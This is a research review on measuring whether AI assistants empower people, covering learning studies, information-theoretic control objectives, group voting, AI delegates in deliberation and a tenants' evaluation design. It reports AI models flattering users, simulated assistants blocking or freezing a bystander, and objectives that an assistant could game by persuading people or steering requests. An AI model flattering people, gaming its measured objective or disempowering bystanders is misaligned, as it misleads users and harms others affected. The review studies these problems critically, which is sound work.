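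In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs-up more often than average. So did conversations in which people had apparently adopted false beliefs. Conversations with signs of distorted value judgments or actions were the exception, probably because people had noticed and regretted what happened.

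This evidence partly favors control objectives, because their supporters argue that training on people's ratings encourages flattery. But a control objective wouldn't necessarily discourage flattery either. If an assistant persuades a man that his colleagues are spying on him, he can still quit, complain or confront them. If the belief makes him do more varied things with bigger consequences, his effective empowerment may even rise.

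The rates are rough. The classifier flagged severely distorted beliefs in only 1 conversation in 1,300, so a few mistakes can skew the count. If it wrongly flagged just 1 ordinary conversation in 2,000, about two-thirds of those cases would be errors. The rates could also be too low, because people who regret following advice may never come back to say so. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, and a Claude model judged conversations with Claude. The study also doesn't compare people's beliefs with what they would have believed without an assistant.

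### Learning with AI help

Experiments on learning can test whether people who get more done with an assistant also understand more when they no longer have it.

In a trial, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave some of about 1,000 high school students access to GPT-4 while they practiced mathematics. As *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports, these students did 48 percent better than a control group on the practice problems, but 17 percent worse on a later exam without AI. A version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of solutions led to better exam scores than the plain version.

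Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found a similar loss among programmers. They asked 52 people to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Half could use an AI assistant that could write complete solutions. This group scored 17 percent lower than the others on a quiz taken afterward without AI, and hadn't completed the tasks significantly faster. Anthropic notes in its summary that the quiz covered ideas participants had used only minutes before.

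According to InfoQ (2026), people who used the assistant for conceptual questions scored at least 65 percent on the quiz, while those who had it write the code scored below 40 percent. But people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked conceptual questions may have scored higher because they were keener to learn.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports an experiment with logic puzzles in three phases, with AI available only in the second. In the last phase, people who had asked for help solved 3.42 items a minute, and people who hadn't solved 3.86. The researchers randomized the cost of asking for help but not who asked, so some of this gap may reflect differences between the two groups. People's performance with AI also consistently overstated what they could do later without it, so a control measure that includes the assistant's help could overstate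 what a person can do alone.

The most careful evidence for AI help comes from Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*. They gave 211 Middlebury College students up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. A randomly chosen group could use AI. On a test taken without AI right afterward, that group scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the rest. A week later, the gap was 3.9 points. If AI access made no difference, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 7 percent of the time.

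The immediate gain is less certain than it looks, because students with AI access were also more likely to admit breaking the test rules. Excluding students who admitted this reduces the gain from 0.28 to 0.15 standard deviations. But nobody broke the rules in the second session, and the average effect in 14 other experiments was 0.19, so it would be wrong to conclude that AI help generally harms learning. Contractor and Reyes also fixed the time available, whereas students outside a laboratory may use AI to finish sooner and then do something else.

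They read the students' conversations with ChatGPT and divided the AI users by what they had asked it to do. The figures are differences from the students without AI, in standard deviations:

| Use of AI | Share of AI users | First essay, AI allowed | Test right after | Essay a week later, no AI | Test a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly explaining | 61% | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
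| Explaining and writing | 27% | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Mainly writing | 9% | 1.50 | 0.29 | −0.14 | −0.24 |

Measuring what the students could produce with AI would have put the last group far ahead, but its advantage was gone a week later. The last row describes only about half a dozen students, who chose to work this way, so it can't establish much alone. But in four of six other experiments that Contractor and Reyes review, steering people toward using AI to learn rather than to do the work for them improved their later test scores.

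AI can also teach by guiding and evaluating people while they do the work themselves. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes a trial in which 968 participants practiced empathic communication this way. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures, a large effect.

### Whether predictable code teaches

These results raise the question of whether beginners lose something by using the code assistant that Ellis and colleagues trained, which writes the predictable part of a program and stops where the programmer has a decision to make. An experienced programmer loses little, because the predictable part is mostly typing for her, but that part may be what a beginner needs to learn.

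In Shen and Tamkin's first task, participants had to write a timer that printed a message every second while other functions ran. In Trio, this requires a structure called a nursery, which starts the tasks and keeps track of them. Suppose a language model trained on many Trio programs gives the next line of the nursery a probability of 0.95. Under the threshold from Ellis and colleagues' simulations, the assistant would write the line. That leaves the beginner to decide what message the timer prints, which is a real choice but won't teach her Trio.

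The line is predictable to the model but not to her. If she would have written it only one time in twenty, the probability that matters for her effective empowerment is closer to 0.05. So the problem is partly with the estimate, not the objective. An assistant that accurately estimated her behavior would stop before the line.

When the assistant stops, a beginner might learn something from writing the rest herself. Shen and Tamkin think the participants without AI learned more because they ran into errors and had to resolve them. The trained assistant in Ellis and colleagues' user study offered only about a third as much text as the untrained one, so it left people more to write. But a beginner can also stay stuck. Ellis and colleagues' method lets the assistant only continue the program or stop, whereas asking for explanations was among the ways of working that preserved learning in Shen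 and Tamkin's trial.

Finished programs don't show what their authors learned, either. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of 10,419 users of the competitive programming site Codeforces, points out that two programmers can produce the same output with AI even if one used it to practice and the other used it instead of practicing. Ellis and colleagues' method trains on finished programs, so it can't distinguish code that taught its author something from code she already knew how to write.

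Researchers could test how much this matters by randomly assigning people who are new to a software library to the trained assistant, an ordinary assistant or none, then giving them all a quiz without AI a week later. They would also need to include experienced programmers, because the same assistant might save an expert an hour of typing but do the part of the task that a beginner wanted to learn.

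## What the control measure leaves out about participation

A resident who has the right to speak at council meetings has the same formal empowerment whether she goes to every meeting or to none, because channel capacity measures how much her possible actions could affect what happens, not which ones she takes. In Zimmerman's theory, her participation matters because joining, organizing and voting belong to the behavioral component of psychological empowerment.

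The AI researchers deliberately measure potential, such as the potential of a corkscrew, which people like to own even when they have no bottle to open. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) explains the idea with the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster's maxim that he would always act to increase the number of available choices.

### Options that nobody uses

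Formal empowerment doesn't depend on whether people use their options, which is an advantage when they freely decide not to take part. A woman who stepped down after chairing her block association for ten years can still go to its meetings. If her score fell whenever she stayed at home, an assistant that maximized it would have a reason to nag her into taking part again. An assistant that targets formal empowerment only has to keep the option open to her.

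Perkins describes a 1990 study of New York block associations in which the drawbacks of participating significantly hindered members from taking part. Leaders who managed these drawbacks and the benefits well got more participation. Many associations whose leaders did not do so became inactive or closed.

Suppose a mother has nobody to look after her children on the evening of the meeting. She could take them along or leave them with a neighbor she doesn't much like, so going is still one of her possible actions. Her channel capacity is therefore the same as if she had a babysitter, and an assistant would get no credit for finding her one.

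Effective empowerment depends on the actions people tend to take, so a mother who never goes to the meeting would score 0 for it. The retired chairwoman would also score 0, and so would a man who goes every week and always votes the same way. An assistant that maximized this measure couldn't tell from the score who needs a babysitter and who wants to be left alone.

Options can also shrink when people don't use them. As parents and students stopped coming to the school council in New Haven, meetings failed for lack of a quorum and the teachers decided more without them. People who stay away also miss out on any confidence they would have gained by taking part. A measure with a long enough time horizon could include these losses, but only if its model of the world describes how absence today affects influence next year. The grid worlds and kitchens in the AI experiments do not model attendance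 rules such as a quorum.

### One vote among five

People usually participate with others, and Perkins even defines empowerment as collective. Formal empowerment applies to one agent at a time. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, for instance, assume a robot that aims to empower a single human. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* extends the measure to several agents, but each still tries to control its own future and treats what the others do as noise. When two such agents were tied together in a simulation, they cooperated if their strengths were similar, and otherwise the stronger one dominated.

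Suppose five residents vote on whether an empty lot should become a playground or a parking lot. One of them, Marta, has no idea how the other four will vote, so each seems to her equally likely to choose either. Her vote decides the matter only if the others split two against two, which happens 6 times in 16. If she votes for the playground, it wins 11 times in 16, and if she votes against it, 5 times in 16. Her formal empowerment over the result is therefore:

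- 1 − h(5/16) = 1 − 0.896 ≈ 0.10 bits

Here h is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with the given probability. If Marta decided alone, she would have 1 bit of control, so an assistant that maximized her control would favor making her the sole decider. It would also favor scheduling the vote for an evening when two of her neighbors are away, because with three voters her control would rise to 0.19 bits.

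Maximizing the sum of all five residents' control doesn't solve the problem:

| Who votes | Bits per voter | Sum over all five residents | Average chance that a resident gets the option she prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 0.10 | 0.52 | 69% |
| Three | 0.19 | 0.57 | 65% |
| One | 1 | 1 | 60% |

The last column assumes that each resident is equally likely to prefer either option, whatever the others prefer. The sum is almost twice as high when one person decides, but residents then get what they want less often.

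When influence is small, the number of bits grows with the square of that influence. If a vote raises the chance of the playground from 50 percent to 50 percent plus *d*, it carries about 2.9 × *d*² bits. Someone with twice the influence therefore has four times the bits, so moving influence from several people to one raises the total number of bits.

Marta's figure also depends on what she knows. If she votes last and has seen the others split evenly, she has 1 bit, and if three of them already agree, she has none. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) gives the same two values for an action that settles the result and an action that never changes it. Voting last after seeing the others' votes gives Marta 0.375 bits on average, more than three times what she has if she votes without knowing them. An assistant could therefore raise her control by finding out how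 her neighbors voted, though they might object.

### Helping one person in a shared space

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) tests how an assistant's help for one person affects someone else. The experiments use five-by-five grid worlds with walls, boxes, a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander each try to reach a goal square, and when either succeeds, that goal moves to another free square. The assistant learns by trial and error to increase the user's effective empowerment over the next three moves. Its training neither rewards nor penalizes effects on the bystander.

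Afterwards, the researchers compared the bystander's effective empowerment with what it was when the assistant acted at random. They call the bystander disempowered if it was lower. They also trained assistants that infer the user's goal and help her reach it. Each row of the table is based on 100 random layouts and gives the share in which the bystander was disempowered:

| What the assistant can do | Increases the user's control | Infers the user's goal |
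|---|---|---|
| Walk around and push boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Walk around, push and pull boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The paper's range of 27 to 96 percent covers both kinds of assistant, and the control objective did better in every row. The difference between the objectives was significant only in the last two rows, where the assistant was most capable. Yang and colleagues think the assistant that inferred goals froze the bystander because it treated her movements as interference. The other assistant already modeled her as moving at random, so it had less reason to stop her.

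How bystanders lost control is more instructive than how often they did. One assistant pushed boxes toward the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and stood on the goal for the rest of the game. Another moved boxes into a narrow passage and stayed there. In a third layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant left her there because the user never needed that square.

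The last case counts as disempowerment only because an assistant that moves boxes at random would free the bystander sooner or later. She lost nothing compared with having no assistant. The definition also counts any loss, however small, so an assistant whose effects on the bystander were random might reduce her control in about half of the layouts. Rates of 27 to 56 percent are therefore hard to interpret without knowing the size of the losses, though a rate of 96 percent is clearly too high to be chance.

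According to the paper's theorem, the bystander loses overall if the assistant helps the user at the bystander's expense often enough for the losses to exceed any gains elsewhere. The theorem mostly adds up gains and losses, and a designer can't use it to predict how often an assistant will choose such actions. The bystanders were simulated path planners that never adapted, whereas a person who kept finding her way blocked might complain to the user.

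Yang and colleagues then tried an assistant that maximized the sum of the user's and the bystander's effective empowerment. They used 110 layouts in which people had to fetch a key before they could score at their goal. The assistant that served only the user had disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. Maximizing the sum increased the bystander's control in 52 percent of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander reached her goals more often, but the user reached hers significantly less often. Whether that trade is fair depends on how much weight each person should get, and the researchers say that nobody has a correct answer to check those weights against.

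The sum probably worked better here than it would in Marta's vote. An assistant can often unblock one person without taking away most of the other's control, but in a vote, more influence for Marta means less for her neighbors.

### Measures for a whole group

One reply is that researchers can define control for groups. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication* (2020) uses the most information that everybody's actions together can carry about the next state, as if the group were "a single organism". The paper calls this joint empowerment. Yang and colleagues use the same name for their sum, which can be very different. By the 2020 paper's definition, five residents voting by majority have a joint empowerment of 1 bit, because their votes together settle the result. If Marta alone decides, it's still 1 bit. An assistant that maximized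 this measure would have no preference between democracy and dictatorship, but it would oppose the city ignoring the vote, since the residents' joint empowerment would then fall to 0.

*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that agents rewarded for influencing each other may collect rewards by exchanging arbitrary messages that lead to nothing useful. Similarly, a residents' association with a busy group chat could score well without making any decisions.

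Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, deal with the distribution of power explicitly. They first compute each person's capability-based power and then combine everybody's:

- power of the group = −log2 of the sum, over all people, of 2^(−ξ × the person's power)

Because the parameter ξ is positive, people with little power contribute the largest terms and someone with unlimited power adds nothing. An assistant therefore raises the total most by helping people with little power. Heitzig and Potham chose this form because they worry mainly about people losing power, and because they want a transfer from a more powerful person to a less powerful one to count as an improvement.

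If ξ is 1 and the exponent ζ is 2, the residents' group power is −2.4 when all five vote, −2.7 when three vote and −3.1 when one decides. Higher values are better, so this assistant's objective favors having everyone vote. Even a plain sum of capability-based power would rank the three arrangements in this order, because it depends on how often people get what they want rather than on bits.

This answers the objection that control measures favor a sole decider, but it still leaves out participation. Suppose an AI system inferred each resident's preference from her messages and shopping, and had the city build whatever most of them wanted. Each resident would get her preferred option 69 percent of the time, as she would with a vote, so the group's power would also be the same. But none of them would have argued with a neighbor, changed her mind, or found out who owns the lot.

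### Influence that people have because institutions need them

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that participation protects people in ways they hardly notice. Their argument about states, economies and culture runs roughly as follows:

1. These systems serve people fairly well, partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, and partly because the systems need human labor and thought.
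2. If AI does more of this work, the systems will need people less.
3. People will then have less influence, both through deliberate steering and through being needed.
4. Each system affects the others. Companies that profit from replacing workers, for instance, can use the money to influence policy.
5. People could therefore lose control of their societies permanently, even if no AI system ever tries to seize power.

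Governments are the clearest example. They need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gives them a reason to educate people and listen to them. Officials can also refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by AI profits to governments funded by oil, which depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. Elections might continue while politicians relied on AI systems to decide which laws to pass and how to write them. Services could improve meanwhile, so many people might not see a problem.

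The comparison with oil supports the mechanism but doesn't show that it is inevitable. Norway has a great deal of oil and is still a democracy, although it was one before it found the oil. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes this kind of scenario and notes that such accounts assume AI will keep advancing without interruption. The second step also requires AI to replace people across most of the economy and government, not just help them.

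If the argument is right, a measure of individual control would leave out most of what people lose when they lose the vote. When a million people vote at random between two options, each has about half a millionth of a bit of control over the outcome. A light switch gives a person 1 bit of control over whether the light is on, roughly two million times as much. By this measure, an assistant that gave someone a new light switch in exchange for her vote would greatly increase her control. She could keep gaining control over her apartment while she and other citizens lost their influence over the country. Joint empowerment would fall with that loss, because the voters together have 1 bit of control as long as the election decides something.

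### AI that takes part on people's behalf

Researchers have already proposed or tested AI representatives for individual people. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) lists proxies for shareholder votes, as well as agents that attend meetings for absent colleagues, speak in a user's voice or negotiate for the user. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) describes personal agents that citizens could adapt to their own preferences and that might vote for them. Voters seem less keen on AI in office. In Tama City, a suburb of Tokyo with about 150,000 people, support for an "AI mayor" fell in later elections, to 516 votes in 2022. But one AI candidate for a whole city is weak evidence of whether people would use an agent of their own.

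The best evidence on personal agents in group decisions comes from *Habermolt* (2026), by Low, Duys and colleagues, who run a public website where AI agents deliberate for their users. Each agent interviews its user and keeps notes on her views. It then joins debates by itself, writes an opinion for her, ranks proposed statements, and can propose its own. A voting rule picks the winning statement. The user can change anything the agent has written at any time, and a weekly email shows her something it did that might misrepresent her.

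She has given up very little by the standard of channel capacity, because she can still edit everything. But only 8 of the 91 users for whom the site's agents had submitted opinions revised one. The others may have been satisfied with those opinions or may not have looked at them.

The opinions suggest that satisfaction isn't the whole explanation. Low and colleagues measured the similarity of opinions within each debate, where 1 is the closest match. Opinions that agents wrote on their own averaged 0.745, and those that followed an interview about the topic averaged 0.649. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same four words. Agents with longer notes about their users didn't write more distinctive opinions. Only 33 opinions came from interviews, against 766 from agents acting alone, and similarity is an imperfect sign of misrepresentation. Still, if agents tend to express the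 underlying model's habits, a debate among 54 of them contains fewer than 54 points of view.

The winning statements were also vague. Two AI judges rated how concrete they were at 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5, although the statements scored well for matching the opinions of the agents' users. Statements that most of the agents could accept tended to be general.

The users also missed the debates. Many theorists value deliberation because people may change their minds when they hear other people's reasons, but here most of those reasons went to the agents. Low and colleagues say they can't yet tell whether reading the results changes users' views. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) warns that people who let AI form their opinions may become less able to reason for themselves. It recommends that AI help be optional, that people approve what AI writes for them, and that they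 get several options instead of one recommendation.

Other projects try to keep people in the discussion. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, discuss an AI system that helps people with different views find common ground. They note that it's hard to achieve broad participation, serious discussion and political equality all at once, and they think AI could ease the conflict. *Agora* (2026) describes a tool that teaches people to find consensus by practicing with AI personas based on human voices. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarizes ten years of experience with the Consul Democracy community, where AI could group similar proposals, translate and moderate while citizens still speak for themselves. Of these uses, practice with a tool like Agora comes closest to the skills in Zimmerman's interactional component.

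### What delegation makes possible

People have always let others act for them, and for good reasons. A nurse who works nights can't go to the planning meeting, so an agent that comments for her doesn't replace anything she would have said there. Delegating a decision she cares less about, such as the color of park benches, may also give her time for the parents' group at her daughter's school. This is consistent with Zimmerman's theory, which allows people to be empowered in one setting and not in another.

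It is unclear whether people would use the time this way. The study of block associations suggests that people participate more when the burdens of participating are reduced, but there it was participation itself that became easier. A babysitter makes it easier for the mother to attend the meeting, whereas an agent gives her a reason to stay at home. She may spend the evening on another cause or rest, which is also a good use of it.

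Marta's choice affects her neighbors as well. If one of the five residents sends an agent to discuss the empty lot, the other four can still persuade each other and perhaps agree on a small playground with a few parking spaces. If the other four all send agents, Marta can go to the meeting in person, but she will have no neighbors to talk to there.

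## Adding the three components to an AI objective, or only measuring them

An assistant that maximizes a tenant's control gets no credit for making her feel capable, explaining the housing office to her or helping her get to a meeting. The obvious repair is to give it some:

- new objective = control + *w* × the added component

Here *w* is a weight that the designers choose. They could add felt control, understanding or participation to the objective, or leave the objective unchanged and use these components only to evaluate the assistant.

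### Rewarding felt control

Suppose the assistant at the housing office gets credit for the tenant's formal empowerment in bits, plus *w* for every point by which she rates her influence higher on a five-point scale. Getting the office to accept a ninth form with a new effect would add 0.17 bits. If *w* is more than 0.17, the assistant gains more by persuading her to rate her influence one point higher. It could tell her that her complaint is excellent, or fail to mention that the inspectors are six months behind. With a smaller *w*, the new form would earn more credit, but flattery would still earn some, and it is easier than changing the office's rules.

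AI models already do some of this without such an objective. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that, in personal disputes where human readers had not sided with the writer, AI models affirmed what the writer had done 51 percent of the time. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that praise from an AI system makes people feel more competent while they reflect less. In an experiment in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people who received information shaped by their own hypotheses became more confident in those hypotheses but got no closer to the truth.

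The most relevant evidence comes from *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), which tested one model with instructions to put accuracy before agreement, to flatter mildly, or to flatter strongly, and with no particular instructions. When a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version was right 81.9 percent of the time, the uninstructed one 59.6 percent and the strongly flattering one 8.7 percent. Two further studies had about 200 participants each. In one, people discussed policy questions with a version of the model, and in the other they got its feedback on emails. People rated the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, but the final emails were about equally good whichever version had commented on them.

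People didn't rate the flattering versions significantly higher than the uninstructed model, so more flattery may do little to raise ratings. But accuracy lowered the assistant's ratings, and people who discussed policy with the accurate version were more likely to become less confident in their opinions than those who used the uninstructed one. An objective that rewards felt control would probably penalize the accurate version for that loss of confidence too.

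Encouragement isn't always flattery. A tenant who wrongly thinks that nobody can make her landlord do anything will probably not file a form, so telling her that most complaints succeed is useful if it's true. Designers could therefore reward accurate beliefs instead of strong ones:

- penalty = (the chance of success she believes she has − her real chance)²

If the objective penalized the gap between a tenant's expected and real chances of success, the assistant would tell a tenant who believes she has a 90 percent chance that it is really 30 percent. However, the assistant could also shrink the penalty by giving worse help to a tenant who underestimates her chances. If she expects a 20 percent chance and really has a 60 percent chance, worse help would lower her real chance toward what she expects. The control term in the objective works against this, but whether it outweighs the penalty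 depends on the weights. The designers would also have to know her real chance, which is the hardest thing here to measure.

### Rewarding understanding or participation

Understanding is a safer thing to reward than a feeling, because flattery doesn't help someone pass a quiz about who can order a repair. But the tenant may not want to learn. She has a sick child and no heating, and an assistant rewarded for her quiz score has a reason to explain the housing code before telling her which form to file, or to hold back the answer until she has tried to work it out herself. A teacher may do this because students are in school to learn, but the tenant came to get her heating fixed.

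Rewarding participation raises the same problem. An assistant that earns credit for each meeting the tenant attends might pester people like the retired chairwoman. It might also leave some of the tenant's problems unsolved, because people whose heating works have less reason to attend.

Designers could count learning and participation only for people who say they want them. That would remove most of the pestering, but what people say they want depends partly on the conversation. The assistant scores higher when a tenant who would learn slowly says she isn't interested, and when one who would learn quickly says she is. The wish to have a say is also part of Zimmerman's intrapersonal component, so an assistant that influences this wish changes part of what it should support.

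One way around this is to let people choose outside the conversation, as they do when they enroll in a course. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (Komissarov, 2026) describes public courses in which learners experience AI systems' mistakes and flattery in small doses, on the theory that this builds resistance, as a vaccine does. Komissarov argues that warnings alone are too weak. He says nobody has tested the theory for AI, and his evidence so far is his own informal observation of students. But his students signed up to be taught, and an assistant could likewise offer a lesson that the tenant can decline without getting worse help. Designers can make that a fixed rule and not reward the assistant for how many people accept.

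### Monitoring instead of training

If the components are left out of the objective, training doesn't reward the assistant for flattering, lecturing or nagging tenants to raise their scores on those components. Evaluators can still measure whether tenants feel more capable, know more or do more, but the results don't show what to change in training. A survey of several hundred tenants after three months might show that they understand less than before, but not which of the thousands of replies caused the decline.

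Ruiz-Serra and colleagues draw this distinction for a quantity of their own. The floor under goal revelation that they derive from capability-based power is useful at the design stage, because it depends on how likely a person would be to reach goals she may never pursue, and a record of what happened can't show that. They therefore derive another floor that an operator can compute from a deployed system's logs:

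- floor = *p* × log2(*p*/*c*) + (1 − *p*) × log2((1 − *p*)/(1 − *c*))

Here *p* is the share of cases in which people got the outcome they wanted. The chance rate, *c*, is the average number of listed outcomes that a case produces, divided by the number on the list. Suppose tenants are equally likely to want any of eight outcomes, and each case ends in exactly one of them, so *c* is 1/8. If 60 percent get the one they wanted, the floor is 0.91 bits out of a possible 3. If none do, the floor is still 0.19 bits, because reliable failure is informative too, as with the swapped buttons. An operator should therefore check that *p* is above *c* before treating the floor as a good result.

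Ruiz-Serra and colleagues want operators to monitor this quantity but not train on it, because rewarding a system on its own measurement corrupts the measurement. For example, an assistant rewarded for *p* could persuade tenants to ask for things they were going to get anyway, such as a place on a waiting list, and *p* would rise while their influence over their housing stayed the same. They add that the estimate depends on the list of goals, on how the operator divides the log into cases, and on correct labels for what each person wanted. The estimate also doesn't show what the assistant contributed, since the floor would be the same if 60 percent of tenants would have succeeded without it.

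Monitoring can have some of the same effects as training. If developers build several versions and release the one that scores best, they are selecting on the measurement, as training does, only more slowly. Suppose five versions are equally good and their scores differ only by measurement error. On average, the winner's score will overstate its quality by 1.16 times the typical error, and with 1,000 versions by 3.2 times. Choosing among five versions distorts a measure much less than training on it for months, but developers who plan to choose this way should test the winner again with new people.

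### Two studies that measure parts of it

Researchers have already measured parts of psychological empowerment in people who use AI. Ma, Jazmati and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT, what am I missing?*, asked people to prepare to negotiate for a fictional aid organization that needs access to a refugee camp. The camp's commander wants his guards to run the food distribution and wants rations for his militia. Participants had 15 minutes to read 15 documents totaling almost 7,000 words, then up to 17 minutes to answer ten written questions, nine of which counted toward their score.

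Ma and colleagues randomly assigned people to one of four interfaces. One had only the documents and a notepad, and another added a chatbot. The other two included a framework professional negotiators use, covering what each side wants, where they agree and what a deal might look like. AI had filled in the framework beforehand in one of these, while in the other it started empty and filled up as the participant talked with the chatbot. An AI judge, checked against two experienced negotiators, scored how much of a complete answer people covered.

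| | Notepad only | Chatbot | Framework filled in beforehand | Framework filled in by conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the case (0–100) | 26.5 | 28.8 | 29.8 | 33.0 |
| Coverage of the risks of one's own proposal (0–100) | 34.5 | 33.9 | 33.7 | 36.9 |
| Decision agency (1–7) | 5.04 | 5.11 | 5.12 | 5.11 |
| Psychological ownership (1–7) | 5.91 | 5.52 | 5.23 | 5.10 |

Decision agency is the feeling of controlling how the work proceeds, and psychological ownership is the feeling that the result is one's own. People who used AI covered more of the case and felt just as much in control, but they felt less ownership of the work. A developer who asked only about control would have missed that drop. Decision agency is close to Zimmerman's perceived control, though it concerns preparing for the negotiation rather than the negotiation itself. Ownership does not fit any of his three components,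 but Rappaport might have cared about it more than about coverage.

Scoring answers this way is a better way to measure understanding than agree–disagree scales, because two negotiators had worked out in advance what a good answer contains. But participants kept their notes, chat transcripts and AI-written frameworks while they answered, so the scores measure what they could do with those materials, not what they had learned. Ma and colleagues also asked whether preparing had helped people understand the case, but report no results for that question.

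They measured behavior by sorting all 2,992 logged messages to the chatbot by purpose. Among people who used the chatbot, 76 percent of those who built up the framework in conversation asked for at least two of four kinds of analysis, such as what the commander was worried about, compared with 36 percent of those who had the plain chatbot. People asked the AI to check or defend a claim in only 2.4 percent of messages, which is worrying because some of the documents in the task were unreliable.

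Ma and colleagues analyzed 800 of the 1,712 people who started, and the share who finished ranged from 45 to 55 percent depending on the interface. The groups were similar on the recorded characteristics, but people who quit may have differed in patience or interest.

Fu, Antone and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Use Impact Locus of Control*, measured belief more directly. They asked 462 people to write a short summary for a LinkedIn profile, either alone or with one of three AI assistants. One assistant was ordinary GPT-4, another suggested active, upbeat first-person sentences to emphasize internal control, and the third used a formal, passive style that emphasized outside forces. Before and after writing, participants rated four statements, such as "I'm my own boss," from 1 to 5.

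People with jobs moved slightly toward internal control, by 0.048 points, and people without jobs moved 0.03 points the other way. The difference was statistically significant but small, equivalent to about one person in three changing a single answer by one point. The shifts did not differ significantly between writing alone and writing with any of the assistants, so the study doesn't show that AI caused them, despite its title. Writing a professional profile may be more discouraging for someone who is out of work. The four statements also concern life in general, whereas Zimmerman's perceived control is specific to a particular setting.

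Fu and colleagues' advice to designers illustrates the risk of rewarding felt control. They recommend that an assistant detect signs of reduced agency, give unemployed users "fewer but more affirming suggestions", and encourage people to rewrite the text themselves. Fewer suggestions may well help, but an assistant that responds to discouragement with affirmation could raise a job seeker's score for felt control without improving her chances of getting a job.

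### An evaluation for a tenants' advice assistant

Suppose a tenants' association wants to know whether an AI assistant empowers people who have a repair problem. It could assign them at random to the assistant or to its existing telephone advice line, and ask everyone at the start what outcome they want and whether they would like to handle such problems themselves in the future. The measures might be:

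| What it measures | Measure |
|---|---|
| Intrapersonal component | One week in: "How likely are you to get this repair done within 90 days?" (0–100 percent) |
| Interactional component | After 90 days, without the assistant or any notes: who can order the repair, what evidence that person needs, and what to do if the first attempt fails. Housing advisers write the answer key and grade without knowing who used the assistant. |
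| Behavioral component | Actions within the 90 days, from office records where possible: complaints filed, hearings attended, neighbors contacted. Evaluators record whether the tenant or the assistant took each one. |
| Actual control | Share of tenants who got the outcome they named at the start, confirmed by an inspection or a photograph |

The answer key would be useless in another city, which is a drawback of fitting measures to their setting. The association should report each measure separately and decide what would count as failure before it sees the results.

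The clearest evidence against the assistant would be that its users were more confident but got no more repairs. If its users expect a 70 percent chance of success, the telephone group expects 55 percent, and half of each group gets the repair, the assistant has made people feel more powerful without making them more able to get a repair. Lower confidence wouldn't count against the assistant if its users' expectations were closer to the actual success rate.

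More repairs with worse answers to the questions would be a mixed result. It would probably be good overall for tenants who had said they only wanted the heating fixed. It would count against the assistant for those who had wanted to manage on their own next time, especially if the association might not be able to pay for the assistant next year. Fewer actions would also be ambiguous, because a quick repair leaves less to do. The drop would count against the assistant if tenants who had wanted to work with their neighbors stopped doing so and the repairs were no faster.

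The association would need about 390 tenants in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in successful repairs from 50 to 60 percent. It should probably assign whole landlords instead of individual tenants, which would require more tenants. If a landlord has one repair crew, the assistant's users may get their heating back sooner because the crew reaches the telephone group later. The assistant would then look effective even if the crew did no more repairs than before.
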